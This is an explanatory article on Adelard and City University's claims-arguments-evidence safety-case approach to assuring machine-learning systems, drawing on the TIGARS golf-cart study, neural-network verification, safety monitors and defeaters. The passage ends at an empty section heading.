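# Disruptive assurance: Adelard and City University's safety-case approach to machine learning

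## Why did Adelard and City University want a new way to assure machine learning?

Disruptive assurance is an approach to showing that systems built on machine learning, such as self-driving cars, are safe enough to use. It comes from Adelard, a London consultancy specialising in the safety of computer-based systems, and City, University of London. Assurance means gaining justified confidence in a system before anyone depends on it. For most safety-critical software, this relies heavily on standards, with the developer following a prescribed process and an assessor checking that they did. This approach suits machine learning poorly because a trained model gets its behaviour from data, not from rules that a programmer wrote and a colleague can inspect.

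Robin Bloomfield, Heidy Khlaaf, Philippa Ryan Conmy and Gareth Fletcher introduced the approach in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), an article in the IEEE magazine *Computer*. They proposed that developers state explicit claims about what a system does and use evidence to argue for those claims in a form that an outsider can challenge. Members of the group published reusable templates for such arguments in 2021, and Bloomfield went on to develop a stricter version, Assurance 2.0, with John Rushby of the American institute SRI.

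### Adelard, City and TIGARS

All four authors worked at Adelard. Bloomfield helped found the firm, now part of NCC Group, and is also a professor at City. He began his career on control and protection systems for nuclear plants, according to the biography attached to his *Assuring Transformative Technologies*. This experience is relevant because most of the method was developed around reactors.

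Adelard also has a commercial interest in arguing for safety cases, because it sells ASCE, a software tool for building them. *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, which City, University of London wrote for the UK's 2021 research assessment, repeats Adelard's figure of more than 300 organisations using the tool. Adelard's reasons still deserve to be judged on their merits, and the main ones are easy to check.

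The 2019 article came out of the TIGARS project (Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS). Adelard led it, with City, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Witz Corporation as partners. The main funder was the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York run together. The article also credits the UK Department for Transport, but Adelard's *TIGARS* page lists the UK Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure as the second funder. The project ran trials on an experimental vehicle and ended with a set of short technical notes, collected in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020).

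### Safety cases and the CAE notation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A case for a shuttle on a private campus therefore doesn't show that the same shuttle is safe on a motorway. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any important property, such as security or reliability.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, defined a safety case as a "documented body of evidence" that gives sound and persuasive grounds for considering a system safe enough for its intended use. A later British defence standard put the structured argument first and the evidence second. But Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, observed that in practice engineers still divided up their claims very informally and that "argumentation is seldom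 explicit".

Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is Adelard's notation for making the reasoning in a safety case explicit. A claim is a statement about the system or part of it. Evidence is the factual material that bears on a claim, such as test results, design documents or a record of past service. An argument links evidence to a claim, or narrower claims (subclaims) to a broader one. A side claim gives the reason a particular step in the argument holds. If an engineer argues that a car is safe because its brakes, steering and sensors each work, a side claim has to add that their interactions create no danger, which is often harder to show than any of the subclaims.

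The scheme resembles one that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958, in which a "warrant" links evidence to a claim, but Bloomfield and Bishop recall that Adelard's version developed "somewhat independently". They trace it from their work around the public inquiry into the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, through a European research project called SHIP, to the safety-case manual that Adelard published in 1998. Adelard also drafted the safety-case requirements for the UK's defence standards, and the 1997 edition of one of them, Def Stan 00-55, was the first standard to explicitly require a safety case for software. In the nuclear industry, Guerra of Adelard reported in *Understanding, assessing and justifying I&C systems using Claims, Arguments and Evidence* (2014) that seven European regulators recommended CAE for structured justifications. The other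 common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came from the University of York and dominated UK defence work by 2010. GSN diagrams show context and assumptions as boxes, while in CAE most of them appear in the accompanying prose.

A free choice of argument steps makes a case hard to review. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, therefore analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, the CAE blocks. There are five:

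- Decomposition divides a claim into parts.
- Concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object.
- Calculation or proof derives a claim mathematically from other claims.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a claim to evidence that supports it directly.

An invented example shows how the blocks are used. A driverless shuttle circles a hospital campus at no more than 5 metres per second (18 km/h), with an attendant aboard who can press an emergency brake. Its operator wants to claim that the vehicle is adequately safe.

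1. Concretion. No test could support or refute "adequately safe". The operator makes it precise: on this loop, at this speed and with the attendant aboard, the shuttle causes each kind of injury less often than a limit that the hospital has agreed. The side claim is that the limits are the right ones.
2. Decomposition. The operator divides the claim by kind of accident: striking a pedestrian, striking another vehicle, throwing a passenger to the floor and so on. The side claim is that the list is complete. For pedestrians, after some allowance for the attendant, the operator needs to show that the shuttle fails to stop by itself for a person standing in its path in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.
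3. Calculation. At 5 metres per second a delay of half a second uses up 2.5 metres, and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes another 5 (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The shuttle stops within 7.5 metres. So the claim follows if the brakes always deliver that deceleration, and if the detector triggers them within half a second of a person coming within 10 metres, with fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. The side claim is that the formula holds on the loop's slopes and in the wet.
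4. Substitution. Nobody is going to stand thousands of patients in front of a moving shuttle. The operator replaces the claim about the detector on the campus with the same claim about the detector on a test track, with dummies for people. The side claim is that the track and the dummies match the campus and its pedestrians in every respect that affects the detector.
5. Evidence incorporation. A test can now support or refute the claim. If the detector reacts in time in all of 3,000 independent trials, the results support the claim with 95% confidence. Ten late reactions would count heavily against it.

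The arithmetic is easy here. Most of the doubt is about the side claims, especially the one in the fourth step, because a detector that learned from images may respond quite differently to a patient in a wheelchair at dusk than to a dummy. CAE gives that doubt a definite place in the diagram that a critic can point to.

### Why standards and road miles were not enough

All this takes a lot of work, and developers of self-driving cars had two better-known options. They could comply with a standard, or drive a great many miles and count the accidents.

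Bloomfield and colleagues objected to the first mainly because of its timing, since in 2019 developers had no validated standards, policies or guidance for machine learning and autonomy to comply with. The researchers expected standards to arrive eventually and to play an "important, yet indirect role". The TIGARS notes state more bluntly that developers cannot rely on standards at all for components based on machine learning, and that it is questionable whether they can for the vehicle as a whole.

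Adelard also had an older complaint about prescriptive safety rules that new standards would not resolve. Bloomfield and Bishop drew it from two British safety inquiries, the Robens Report of 1972 and the Cullen Inquiry of 1990. Prescriptive rules are based on past experience, so they go out of date soonest where technology changes fastest. They also let a company meet its legal duty by carrying out the listed actions, even if those actions fail to prevent an accident. Guerra added that testing any program on one input guarantees nothing about how it will behave on other inputs, even close ones. A record of good process does not solve this problem, because it gives no direct evidence of behaviour.

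Standards and safety cases are less opposed than this suggests. According to the TIGARS notes, most system-level standards and frameworks for vehicles, including ISO 26262 and UL 4600, themselves require some form of safety case or safety justification. A developer who tries to comply will probably end up writing an argument anyway.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the second route "drive to safety". For this they relied chiefly on earlier work by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* how many miles a self-driving fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

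Suppose that a fleet causes F deaths per mile. The chance that it covers n miles without any death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for so small a rate is almost exactly e^(−Fn). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, the testers need a run of clean miles so long that a fleet with rate F would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = −ln(0.05) / F

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The numerator is about 3.00, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5 per cent of that distance.

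Even the figure of 275 million is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, testers would have to observe 96 deaths over roughly 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

The result is limited to deaths, which are rare, and to proof before release. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without one. After release, a fleet of 5,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in three months, but the public would be exposed to the risk in the meantime. The formula also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change, so strictly, a software update or a move to a new city restarts the count. An attacker breaks this assumption too, and millions of uneventful miles reveal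 little about an attack that nobody has yet tried. This is presumably why Bloomfield and colleagues thought the method weakest where security threats are involved.

People still argue about the RAND figure. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini of City responded to the suspicion that RAND had picked its numbers to suit its conclusion. Strigini wrote that he did not know about the motives, but that the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. The 2019 article includes the same qualification, calling driving to safety unlikely to succeed "by itself". Both are arguments against relying on miles alone, not against collecting them.

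### What "disruptive assurance" means

Bloomfield and three colleagues reasoned that disruptive innovations need a correspondingly disruptive strategy for assuring them. In practice, the assessor starts by asking what the vehicle must do and whether it does it, rather than whether the developer followed an approved process. Compliance records and trial miles are still useful, but each must now support a particular claim, alongside direct analysis of the product. The team then works through the case in both directions, from the top to find which claims need support, and from the bottom to ask what each kind of evidence can establish. This shows which claims lack adequate support.

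Little of that was new to Adelard. Bloomfield and Bishop had summed up the attitude in 2010 with the slogan "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried", and the five blocks were already five years old, so "disruptive" oversells the method a little. But the subject, machine learning, was new, and so was the degree of doubt. The authors did not know whether the existing blocks would be sufficient for machine learning, or whether the usual engineering remedy of surrounding a doubtful component with different ones, so that nobody has to trust it completely, would be practicable.

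The article therefore offers only an outline of a safety case for an experimental vehicle. The outline runs from top-level claims about the vehicle and its social setting down to claims about its machine-learning model. The article also lists gaps under three headings: requirements, security, and verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose). The authors left out ethics and several kinds of safety analysis.

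A year later a complete case for an autonomous vehicle was still "an open problem", in the words of the TIGARS notes. Specialists had not agreed on what properties such as fairness should mean for AI, and some of the evidence a full case would need did not yet exist. According to the notes, the outline also often omits side claims for conciseness, and a real application would have to state and justify them. Judging by the shuttle, much of the hard work would probably be in those side claims.

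## What did they find missing when they examined an experimental self-driving vehicle?

The vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart that its developers meant to use as a taxi on private land. It carried a stereo camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. An open-source neural network called YOLO (You Only Look Once) detected people and vehicles in the camera images, and other software used the results to set the cart's speed. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the vehicle was not developed to any automotive standard.

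According to the University of York's project page, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS (TIGARS)*, work began with a workshop where the British and Japanese partners identified gaps in the assurance of the cart. The team reviewed the literature, assessed the vehicle, and considered how the partners developed it and what they expected to use it for in about two years. They worked through the outline case from claims to evidence and from evidence to claims, and found some claims that no available evidence could support and some techniques whose results didn't support any needed claim.

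The team ran the cart on rollers indoors, with printed panels standing in for people and cars, and ran its software in a simulator called ViViD. The simulator processed only about 57 seconds of sensor data a minute, and its timing varied so much that the team could not repeat a test exactly. The roller tests revealed two faults that had not shown up in the simulator. A single mistaken brake signal forced the cart to a complete halt before it could accelerate again, which its documentation did not mention, and the object detector, YOLO, often identified a printed car as a bed. Even if every test had gone well, the team would still have lacked a reason to trust the test equipment.

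### Requirements and security

How much trust a vehicle needs depends on what people will use it for, which the developers of a prototype often haven't decided. This left a gap at the top of the safety case that had little to do with machine learning. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an innovation cycle they think is typical of the industry, in which a company builds a platform for trying out technologies and turns it step by step into a product. At the platform stage, nobody can say how reliable the pedestrian detector has to be, because nobody has specified how many pedestrians it will meet, at what speed, or what else will depend on it. A golf cart that stops working on private land is a nuisance, but if a city relied on thousands of them running the same software, one successful attack could strand its commuters.

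A team could instead add requirements as it goes, as many software developers do. The researchers worry that this leads to designs that do not scale or that nobody can deploy. This is plausible, but they give no example of a vehicle that went wrong in this way.

The team assessed security against PAS 11281, a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. Adelard had developed the code, and the British standards body BSI published it in 2018. Its clauses cover security policy and culture, the development process, the upkeep of defences, incident management, secure and safe design, and a company's contribution to security beyond its own products. The team found that the cart's development had addressed security only in a preliminary way, and expected the partners to do more as the project matured.

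They also carried out a hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which specialists ask, for each flow of data in a system, what happens if it stops or carries the wrong values. The security-informed version adds deliberate interference to the possible causes. If the camera sends no image, for example, the hardware may have failed or someone may have tampered with the lens. Either way the cart makes an emergency stop, which is itself a hazard if it happens too often. The team assumed an expert attacker, since anyone will be able to buy such a vehicle and practise on it. False data sent to the planning software could cause the speed control to drive the cart into an obstacle that the lidar had already detected, or to stop it in the middle of a junction.

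Bloomfield and colleagues advised developers to define their innovation cycle explicitly and address security at every stage. They also recommended mapping the clauses of PAS 11281 onto claims in the safety case, and using a partial version of the code where a prototype cannot meet all of it. They advised developers to collect experience as they went, because few people had yet written a safety case that took security into account. They expected the industry to find the code hard to meet. They may well be right, but one research prototype is weak evidence of how far established carmakers fall short.

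### The code around the network

A self-driving car runs a great deal of ordinary software, and here the team had good tools. Static analysis means searching a program for faults without running it. Bloomfield and colleagues applied Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool common among developers of high-integrity software, to the C and C++ code of YOLO. They included its training routines and the third-party code for graphics processors and webcams. The tool flagged several kinds of fault:

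- Memory leaks. The program left files open and failed to release temporary storage, which can end in crashes or corrupted data.
- Unchecked calls to free(), the C function that releases memory. The team thought that these could cause the program to load wrong but plausible weights, the numbers that a network acquires in training and that determine its behaviour.
- Possible divisions by zero in the training code. These matter mainly if the vehicle goes on learning while in use.
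- Breaches of two mandatory MISRA rules, part of a set of guidelines for writing C in critical systems. Because of one of them, a corrupted configuration file could crash YOLO or prevent it from starting.
- A concurrency conflict, in which two parts of the program could use the same stored camera image at once. If the classifier read a corrupted image, it might miss an object or detect one that did not exist. The code belonged to a demonstration, but the team considered what would happen if someone used it in a car.

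These findings don't show that YOLO would cause an accident, or how often. The tool marks places where the code could go wrong, and the team had not yet traced which of them affected classification or training. One corrupted image may do no harm if the next is sound. The analysis also did not cover the trained weights, and repairing every fault on the list would not have enabled YOLO to recognise the printed car. Ordinary bugs can still have serious effects. The notes cite an earlier study of a robot in which an invalid number in the software could cause uncontrolled acceleration.

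The article wrongly states that "no static analysis techniques or tools exist" for code in Python, the language of most machine-learning libraries. The TIGARS notes, published about five months later, cite one such tool, the type checker mypy, and claim only that nothing exists beyond simple checks. Even this narrower claim overlooks Ariadne, an analysis for machine-learning programs that was presented at a workshop in 2018 and is listed in the references of *SpecDetect4ML* (2025).

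Developers now have far more tools. *Automatic Identification of Machine Learning-Specific Code Smells* (2025) describes MLpylint, which searches Python code for patterns that tend to cause problems in machine learning. Meijer, Sandahl and Varró (2026), in *Data-aware Static Analysis*, examine the data along with the code, so they can detect when a scale-sensitive model is trained on unscaled data. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026) develops the idea further, using only summary statistics of the data. *CPyGraph* (2026) works on bytecode, the lower-level instructions that Python's standard interpreter produces from a program.

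The engineers at Adelard may have wanted a stronger tool, one that proves a whole class of errors absent. MLpylint and the data-aware methods look for likely mistakes but offer no such proof, so a narrower version of the complaint may still be valid. Where no suitable analysis exists, the team's drastic fallback was to rewrite the safety-critical Python in a language that existing tools can verify.

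### Pointwise robustness

To say anything about the network itself, the team had to look at formal verification, which means proving that a system has some property for every input in a given set. Much of the interest in verifying neural networks came from adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. Most researchers therefore tried to prove pointwise robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if:

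f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is one image, written as a list of pixel values, and ‖y − x‖ is its distance from another image y. This distance is often measured as the largest change to any single value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If ε lets each value change by at most one brightness step, the neighbourhood of x contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. Nobody could test them all, so a proof that covers them sounds valuable.

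Bloomfield and colleagues thought that proving a model robust to small image changes was worth very little to a safety case. Nothing about driving determines ε, the limit on the size of those changes, and the neighbourhoods in use were arbitrary and conservative. A proof holds only around the images that someone chose, while a car will meet images that nobody can list in advance. Distance in pixel values also matches human perception poorly, since two images equally far from an original can look drastically different from each other. An attacker doesn't need an invisible change either, because covering a stop sign works just as well. Gilmer and colleagues, whose 2018 paper the article cites, had looked for a realistic attack that required an invisible change and found no compelling case.

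The point about future inputs is weaker than it looks, because it counts even more against ordinary tests, which each cover one image while a proof covers a neighbourhood. The objection to the distance measure is more damaging. If it is right, even a complete set of proofs would cover the wrong images. Pointwise robustness could still support a small part of a safety case. Electronic noise in a camera changes pixel values slightly, and a proof could support the claim that noise below a certain level never changes the label of the images checked. The team therefore goes too far in the TIGARS notes when it says that it sees no claim about an autonomous system's safety that pointwise robustness could support.

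### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

The team judged Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, more favourably. It can check more general statements, such as "whenever the inputs lie in this range, the outputs meet that condition". Reluplex works on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of which units pass numbers on, the whole network is a linear function, and the standard technique of linear programming can determine whether any input breaks the condition. A network of 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ such patterns, so Reluplex uses a specialised solver that splits the problem into cases only where it has to.

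Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had already built ACAS Xu as a large lookup table from sensor measurements to advice, so the right answers existed before the neural networks that were to replace the table. The inputs were just five numbers describing the state of the aircraft. Each has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write requirements in those terms, for example that the system must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

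Nobody can do the same for a camera, because a requirement to detect every pedestrian would have to state which possible arrays of pixel values contain one. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that anyone who could write such a specification would probably not need a neural network. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that vision systems may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for vehicle safety. They thought Reluplex might be able to verify some planning software, and asked researchers to devise specifications for machine learning that a safety case could use.

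Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Checks on ACAS Xu originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, which suggests that writing a verifier is no longer the hard part.

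Deciding what to verify is still a problem. Ladner and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem, and most of the competition's vision problems still concern neighbourhoods around single images. One problem uses YOLO, but its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels. The road-sign problems use three photographs for each network. Another set covers camera movement, which real robots do experience, but the movement may be as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

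A more promising problem uses an image generator. It draws the view ahead from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle in front. The verifier checks that a second network recovers roughly the right distance from the picture. This is a genuine specification for perception, though it covers only the pictures the generator can draw.

### The case for putting proof first

Some researchers want to build safety on proof in spite of these difficulties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components. A safety specification states what must not happen. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts a sound upper limit on the probability that it does not:

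P(violation of the specification, given the world model) ≤ p

This offers an answer to Adelard's objection. The specification for a shuttle can be that it strikes nobody, without defining a pedestrian in pixels. But the difficulty moves to the world model, which has to describe pedestrians and how they appear to the camera. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The verifier cannot establish that a model of a real street does this, because the proof assumes the model is accurate. In CAE, the model's adequacy would be a side claim that engineers would have to support with measurements and argument.

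Researchers working on vision-based control have since run into the same problem. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that existing guarantees depend on rigid assumptions, such as fixed limits on perception errors. They combine proof with a separate validation of the perception model to obtain tight bounds on the whole system's safety. So far they have done this for a synthetic example and the "mountain car", a standard toy problem.

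Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, came closer to a real vehicle. They share the objection to pixel distance: a neighbourhood wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could take. So they rendered two images from the same spot in a driving simulator, one clear and one in fog, darkness or low sun, and verified everything on the straight line between them:

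x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

A single number, s, sets the strength of the disturbance. The verifier passes a range of s values through the network layer by layer to calculate guaranteed limits on the steering command. The researchers averaged the steering error along the road and compared it with the error that would use up the car's spare lane width of 0.67 metres on each side.

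The networks were small, took input only from a camera, and controlled only the steering, at 20 miles per hour. On a simulated highway, the calculation agreed with test drives in all six cases that involved a disturbance, though the researchers had tuned one constant of their criterion on that road. On a second road, with tighter bends, it agreed in four of six. Both errors were conservative: the calculation failed to certify a network that stayed in its lane. In the only disturbance case it certified on that road, the car used almost all of its spare width.

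Ghalan and colleagues put the most emphasis on results at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. On the second road, a network trained only on clear images had an acceptable steering error in full-strength fog (0.69 of the limit), but just exceeded the limit at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, the error rose from 0.37 of the limit at full strength to 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60. The network would have passed a check done only at full strength in both conditions. The researchers think this explains why the network left its lane on every lap. But they drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the explanation seems incomplete.

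They tried to prove that a car keeps to its lane in fog, a property that a safety case for a car needs. They offer their results as one part of a safety case and say that proof cannot replace the rest, and Adelard would have little reason to object to that.

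## How do their templates argue that a system with machine learning is safe?

Two years after the *Computer* article, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gave a fuller account of what such a safety case might contain. The team at Adelard wrote it for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the UK Ministry of Defence. A safety-case template is a reusable outline of an argument, which engineers adapt and fill with evidence for their own system. The team intended these templates as scaffolding, so users still have to do much of the hard thinking, whereas a standard form for a will needs only the missing details.

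They had two fairly modest, unarmed systems in mind: a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone.

### From "acceptably safe" to a camera

The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. In UK defence, this means that the people responsible for the system's risks can sign it off, usually because the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. "Acceptably safe", like the shuttle operator's "adequately safe", is too vague to test, so the engineers replace the top claim with the claim that the system meets its safety requirements. The side claim is that the requirements capture everything that matters for safety. The argument then splits the claim about requirements into two by time. The first is that the system meets its requirements when it enters service, and the second is that it will go on meeting them as the system and its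 surroundings change.

The requirements template supports the side claim. Engineers have to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. A requirement can be clear but still invalid, for example if it assumes that pedestrians always use the crossing. For a machine-learning component, most of the detailed requirements are implicit in the training data, because the labelled images determine what the network treats as a car. An engineer can trace a requirement to a group of images and to some test cases, but not to the part of the network that fulfils it, so passing those tests gives only limited support to the general claim.

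The requirements also have to cover every known danger, and the hazard-analysis template supplies the list. It argues that competent people, using a suitable method and sensible risk criteria, found the relevant accidents, their credible causes and the possible controls. This is harder for a driverless vehicle because there is no operator to step in, which removes many of the usual controls, and because nobody has a simple way to convert an error rate on test images into a number of dangerous failures per year.

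In the adaptation template, the developer argues that the agreed changes are the right ones, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation can keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. The effects of retraining can be hard to predict, so Bloomfield and colleagues suggest repeating earlier tests and releasing the new version on a limited scale first. Different versions may then share the roads for a while, and the developer has to show that they interact safely. Not updating may be even riskier, for instance if someone has found a critical flaw.

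The lowest level of the structure covers a component, in this example a camera whose images a neural network classifies. The claim that it recognises objects well enough rests on its development (the choice of algorithm, the data, the training and the tools) and on its performance in real and simulated trials. A side claim has to justify how the engineers combine these two kinds of evidence, which the authors call "extremely important and technically challenging".

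The templates refer to a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The development record might justify 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, and every mile driven without a failure then raises that confidence. Many different starting beliefs are consistent with that 90% figure, so the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If the initial confidence is high enough, the amount of road testing needed becomes feasible. But much of the assurance then comes from the development record, and someone has to defend the initial confidence figure.

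### The safety monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues did not expect a vision network to be good enough by itself, so they turned to defence in depth, the practice of backing up a doubtful component with different ones. One form is a safety monitor, a simpler and more trusted subsystem that watches a complex one and triggers a recovery action. Nuclear plants have protection systems of this kind, and most trading venues have procedures to prevent extreme price movements.

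The designer starts by defining an operational envelope, a range of conditions and behaviour within which the system is safe and useful. A monitor is worth building only if engineers can describe this envelope in terms that are easier to assure than the network. The engineers then argue that the sensor performs adequately, that guards detect when the system is about to leave the envelope, and that the recovery action brings it back in time.

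An environment guard checks whether the system is in the conditions it was built for. This is sometimes easy: a photocell can detect that it is too dark for a drone's camera. It is much harder to detect images that differ from the training data in ways that no single instrument measures. One candidate is learned confidence, in which the network produces a number c between 0 and 1 along with each prediction p. During training, the developers score the network on a mixture of its prediction and the true answer y:

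adjusted prediction = c·p + (1 − c)·y

A low c moves the network's answer closer to the truth but also incurs a penalty, so the network learns to give low values mainly where it is likely to be wrong. The developers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and again after each retraining, because c is not a probability.

A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed limits, such as a maximum speed in bad weather. It works best for the vehicle as a whole, because it is hard to say in advance which outputs of a vision network would be abnormal.

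A health guard checks the state of the network itself. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest attribution-based confidence, which measures whether a prediction survives small changes to the input:

1. Choose a baseline input, such as an image in which every value is zero. Run the network on the real image x and note the label, say "pedestrian", and its score.
2. Calculate each feature's attribution Aⱼ, meaning how much feature xⱼ contributed to that score compared with the baseline. In an image, the features could be pixel values.
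3. Give each feature a probability Pⱼ = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ|Aₖ/xₖ|, so that the features with the strongest influence are the likeliest to change.
4. Make n altered copies of the image. In each copy, replace feature j with its baseline value with probability Pⱼ.
5. Run the network on the copies. The confidence is the share of them that still get the label "pedestrian".

If 186 of 200 copies keep the label, the confidence is 93%. The method needs no access to the network's internals and no recalibration after retraining. But it measures only how stable the label is, not whether it is correct. If the golf cart's detector had labelled every altered copy of the printed car a bed, this guard would have given that label 100% confidence. The paper therefore recommends it only in combination with other guards.

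In their example, Adelard and City University allow machine learning in the sensor but not in the guards or the recovery action. Guards have to be more trustworthy than the sensor they check. Engineers know how to verify conventional software, but they might be unable to verify a guard that had learned its behaviour. This restriction is sensible, but the two confidence measures fit it poorly. Learned confidence is an output of the network being checked, and attribution-based confidence comes from running that network again. Adelard and City University concede that a measure built into the network would probably not be diverse enough by itself. So the simple, independent guards handle darkness and excessive speed, while the subtle cases, where a guard would be most valuable, still depend partly on the network.

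The recovery action may be a brief course correction, a lower speed, a halt or a return to the starting point. It also has drawbacks, as the golf cart's emergency stops did. Bloomfield and colleagues cite experiments on German road signs in which some methods classified over 80% of images correctly with high confidence, and under 0.1% wrongly with high confidence. These methods keep the error rate low by treating up to a fifth of the images as uncertain. A vehicle that slowed down for every uncertain image would be safe but not very useful, although the next image will often resolve the uncertainty.

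### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. The term comes from philosophical work on reasoning, and the templates have a place for defeaters in the CAE diagram, next to the claims they cast doubt on. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For example, if the hospital shuttle's detector reacted late to a long series of patients, this would rebut the claim that it is fast enough. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. If the developers turned out to have tuned the detector to the test dummies, the test results would no longer be a good reason to think the detector is fast enough, though it still might be.

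Adelard held two workshops in 2020 to collect defeaters, one in June on requirements and one in July on sensors, guards and monitors. The participants included staff from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl, and outside experts from the United States and Germany. One defeater from the second workshop was that the sensor and its guard might both fail from a common cause.

Suppose that a vehicle's guard also relies on a camera, and fog blinds both. The claim that the monitored sensor is safe rests on three subclaims, about the sensor, the guards and the recovery action. Tests in clear weather may support all three. The fog undercuts the side claim that the three parts together are enough, because that side claim assumes that the guard still works when the sensor does not. Bloomfield and colleagues list three possible answers:

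- Give the guard a different type of input, for example from lidar.
- Run the guard on a separate computer. This protects against a computer fault, though not against fog.
- Accept that the failures are partly dependent, justify an estimate of how much, and allow for it when calculating confidence.

If the engineers choose lidar, they add a claim that the lidar still works in fog thick enough to stop the camera from seeing, and attach the test results. The defeater then becomes an ordinary part of the case. If they can't find such evidence, they can restrict the vehicle to clear weather, or leave the defeater in the diagram where the person signing off the risk will see it.

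Many of the other answers from the workshops are thin. Several amount to more testing or a broader range of experts, and the entry for the difficulty of comparing and combining performance measures is "Further research". In those places the problem is clearly identified, but the user gets little help in solving it.

### How much independence is worth

The third answer to the fog problem depends on a number that is easy to get wrong. In one of the example claims, two cameras each miss 15% of vehicles, and both miss the same vehicle only 2% of the time. This is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, which is right if the failures are independent. If q is the chance that each camera misses a vehicle and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the general formula is:

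P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

For example, a moderate correlation of 0.3 gives a failure rate of 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 6%, nearly triple the rate for independent cameras. With perfect correlation, the second camera doesn't reduce the failure rate at all.

Bloomfield and colleagues require evidence of independence, but their appendix suggests this may be hard to get. On a standard set of videos, one of the best pedestrian trackers missed about 24% of the people in individual frames and lost about 22% of people for more than four-fifths of their time in view. If misses in different frames were independent, hardly anyone would stay lost for so long. The tracker probably misses the same people repeatedly, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, so extra frames help less than they seem to.

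They make a slip in another example. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. They state that if five independent sensors each have recall and precision of 0.9, a majority vote has 0.991 for both. For recall this is correct:

0.9⁵ + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 10(0.9³)(0.1²) = 0.991

Precision also depends on how common the objects are. If half of the images contain a pedestrian, the majority vote's precision is indeed 0.991. If one in ten does, it is above 0.999. If nine in ten do, a sensor with a precision of 0.9 must be raising false alarms on 90% of the empty images, and the majority vote's precision is also 0.9. This error doesn't affect the template, but an engineer who copied the figure into a real safety case could be badly wrong.

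### The evidence, then and now

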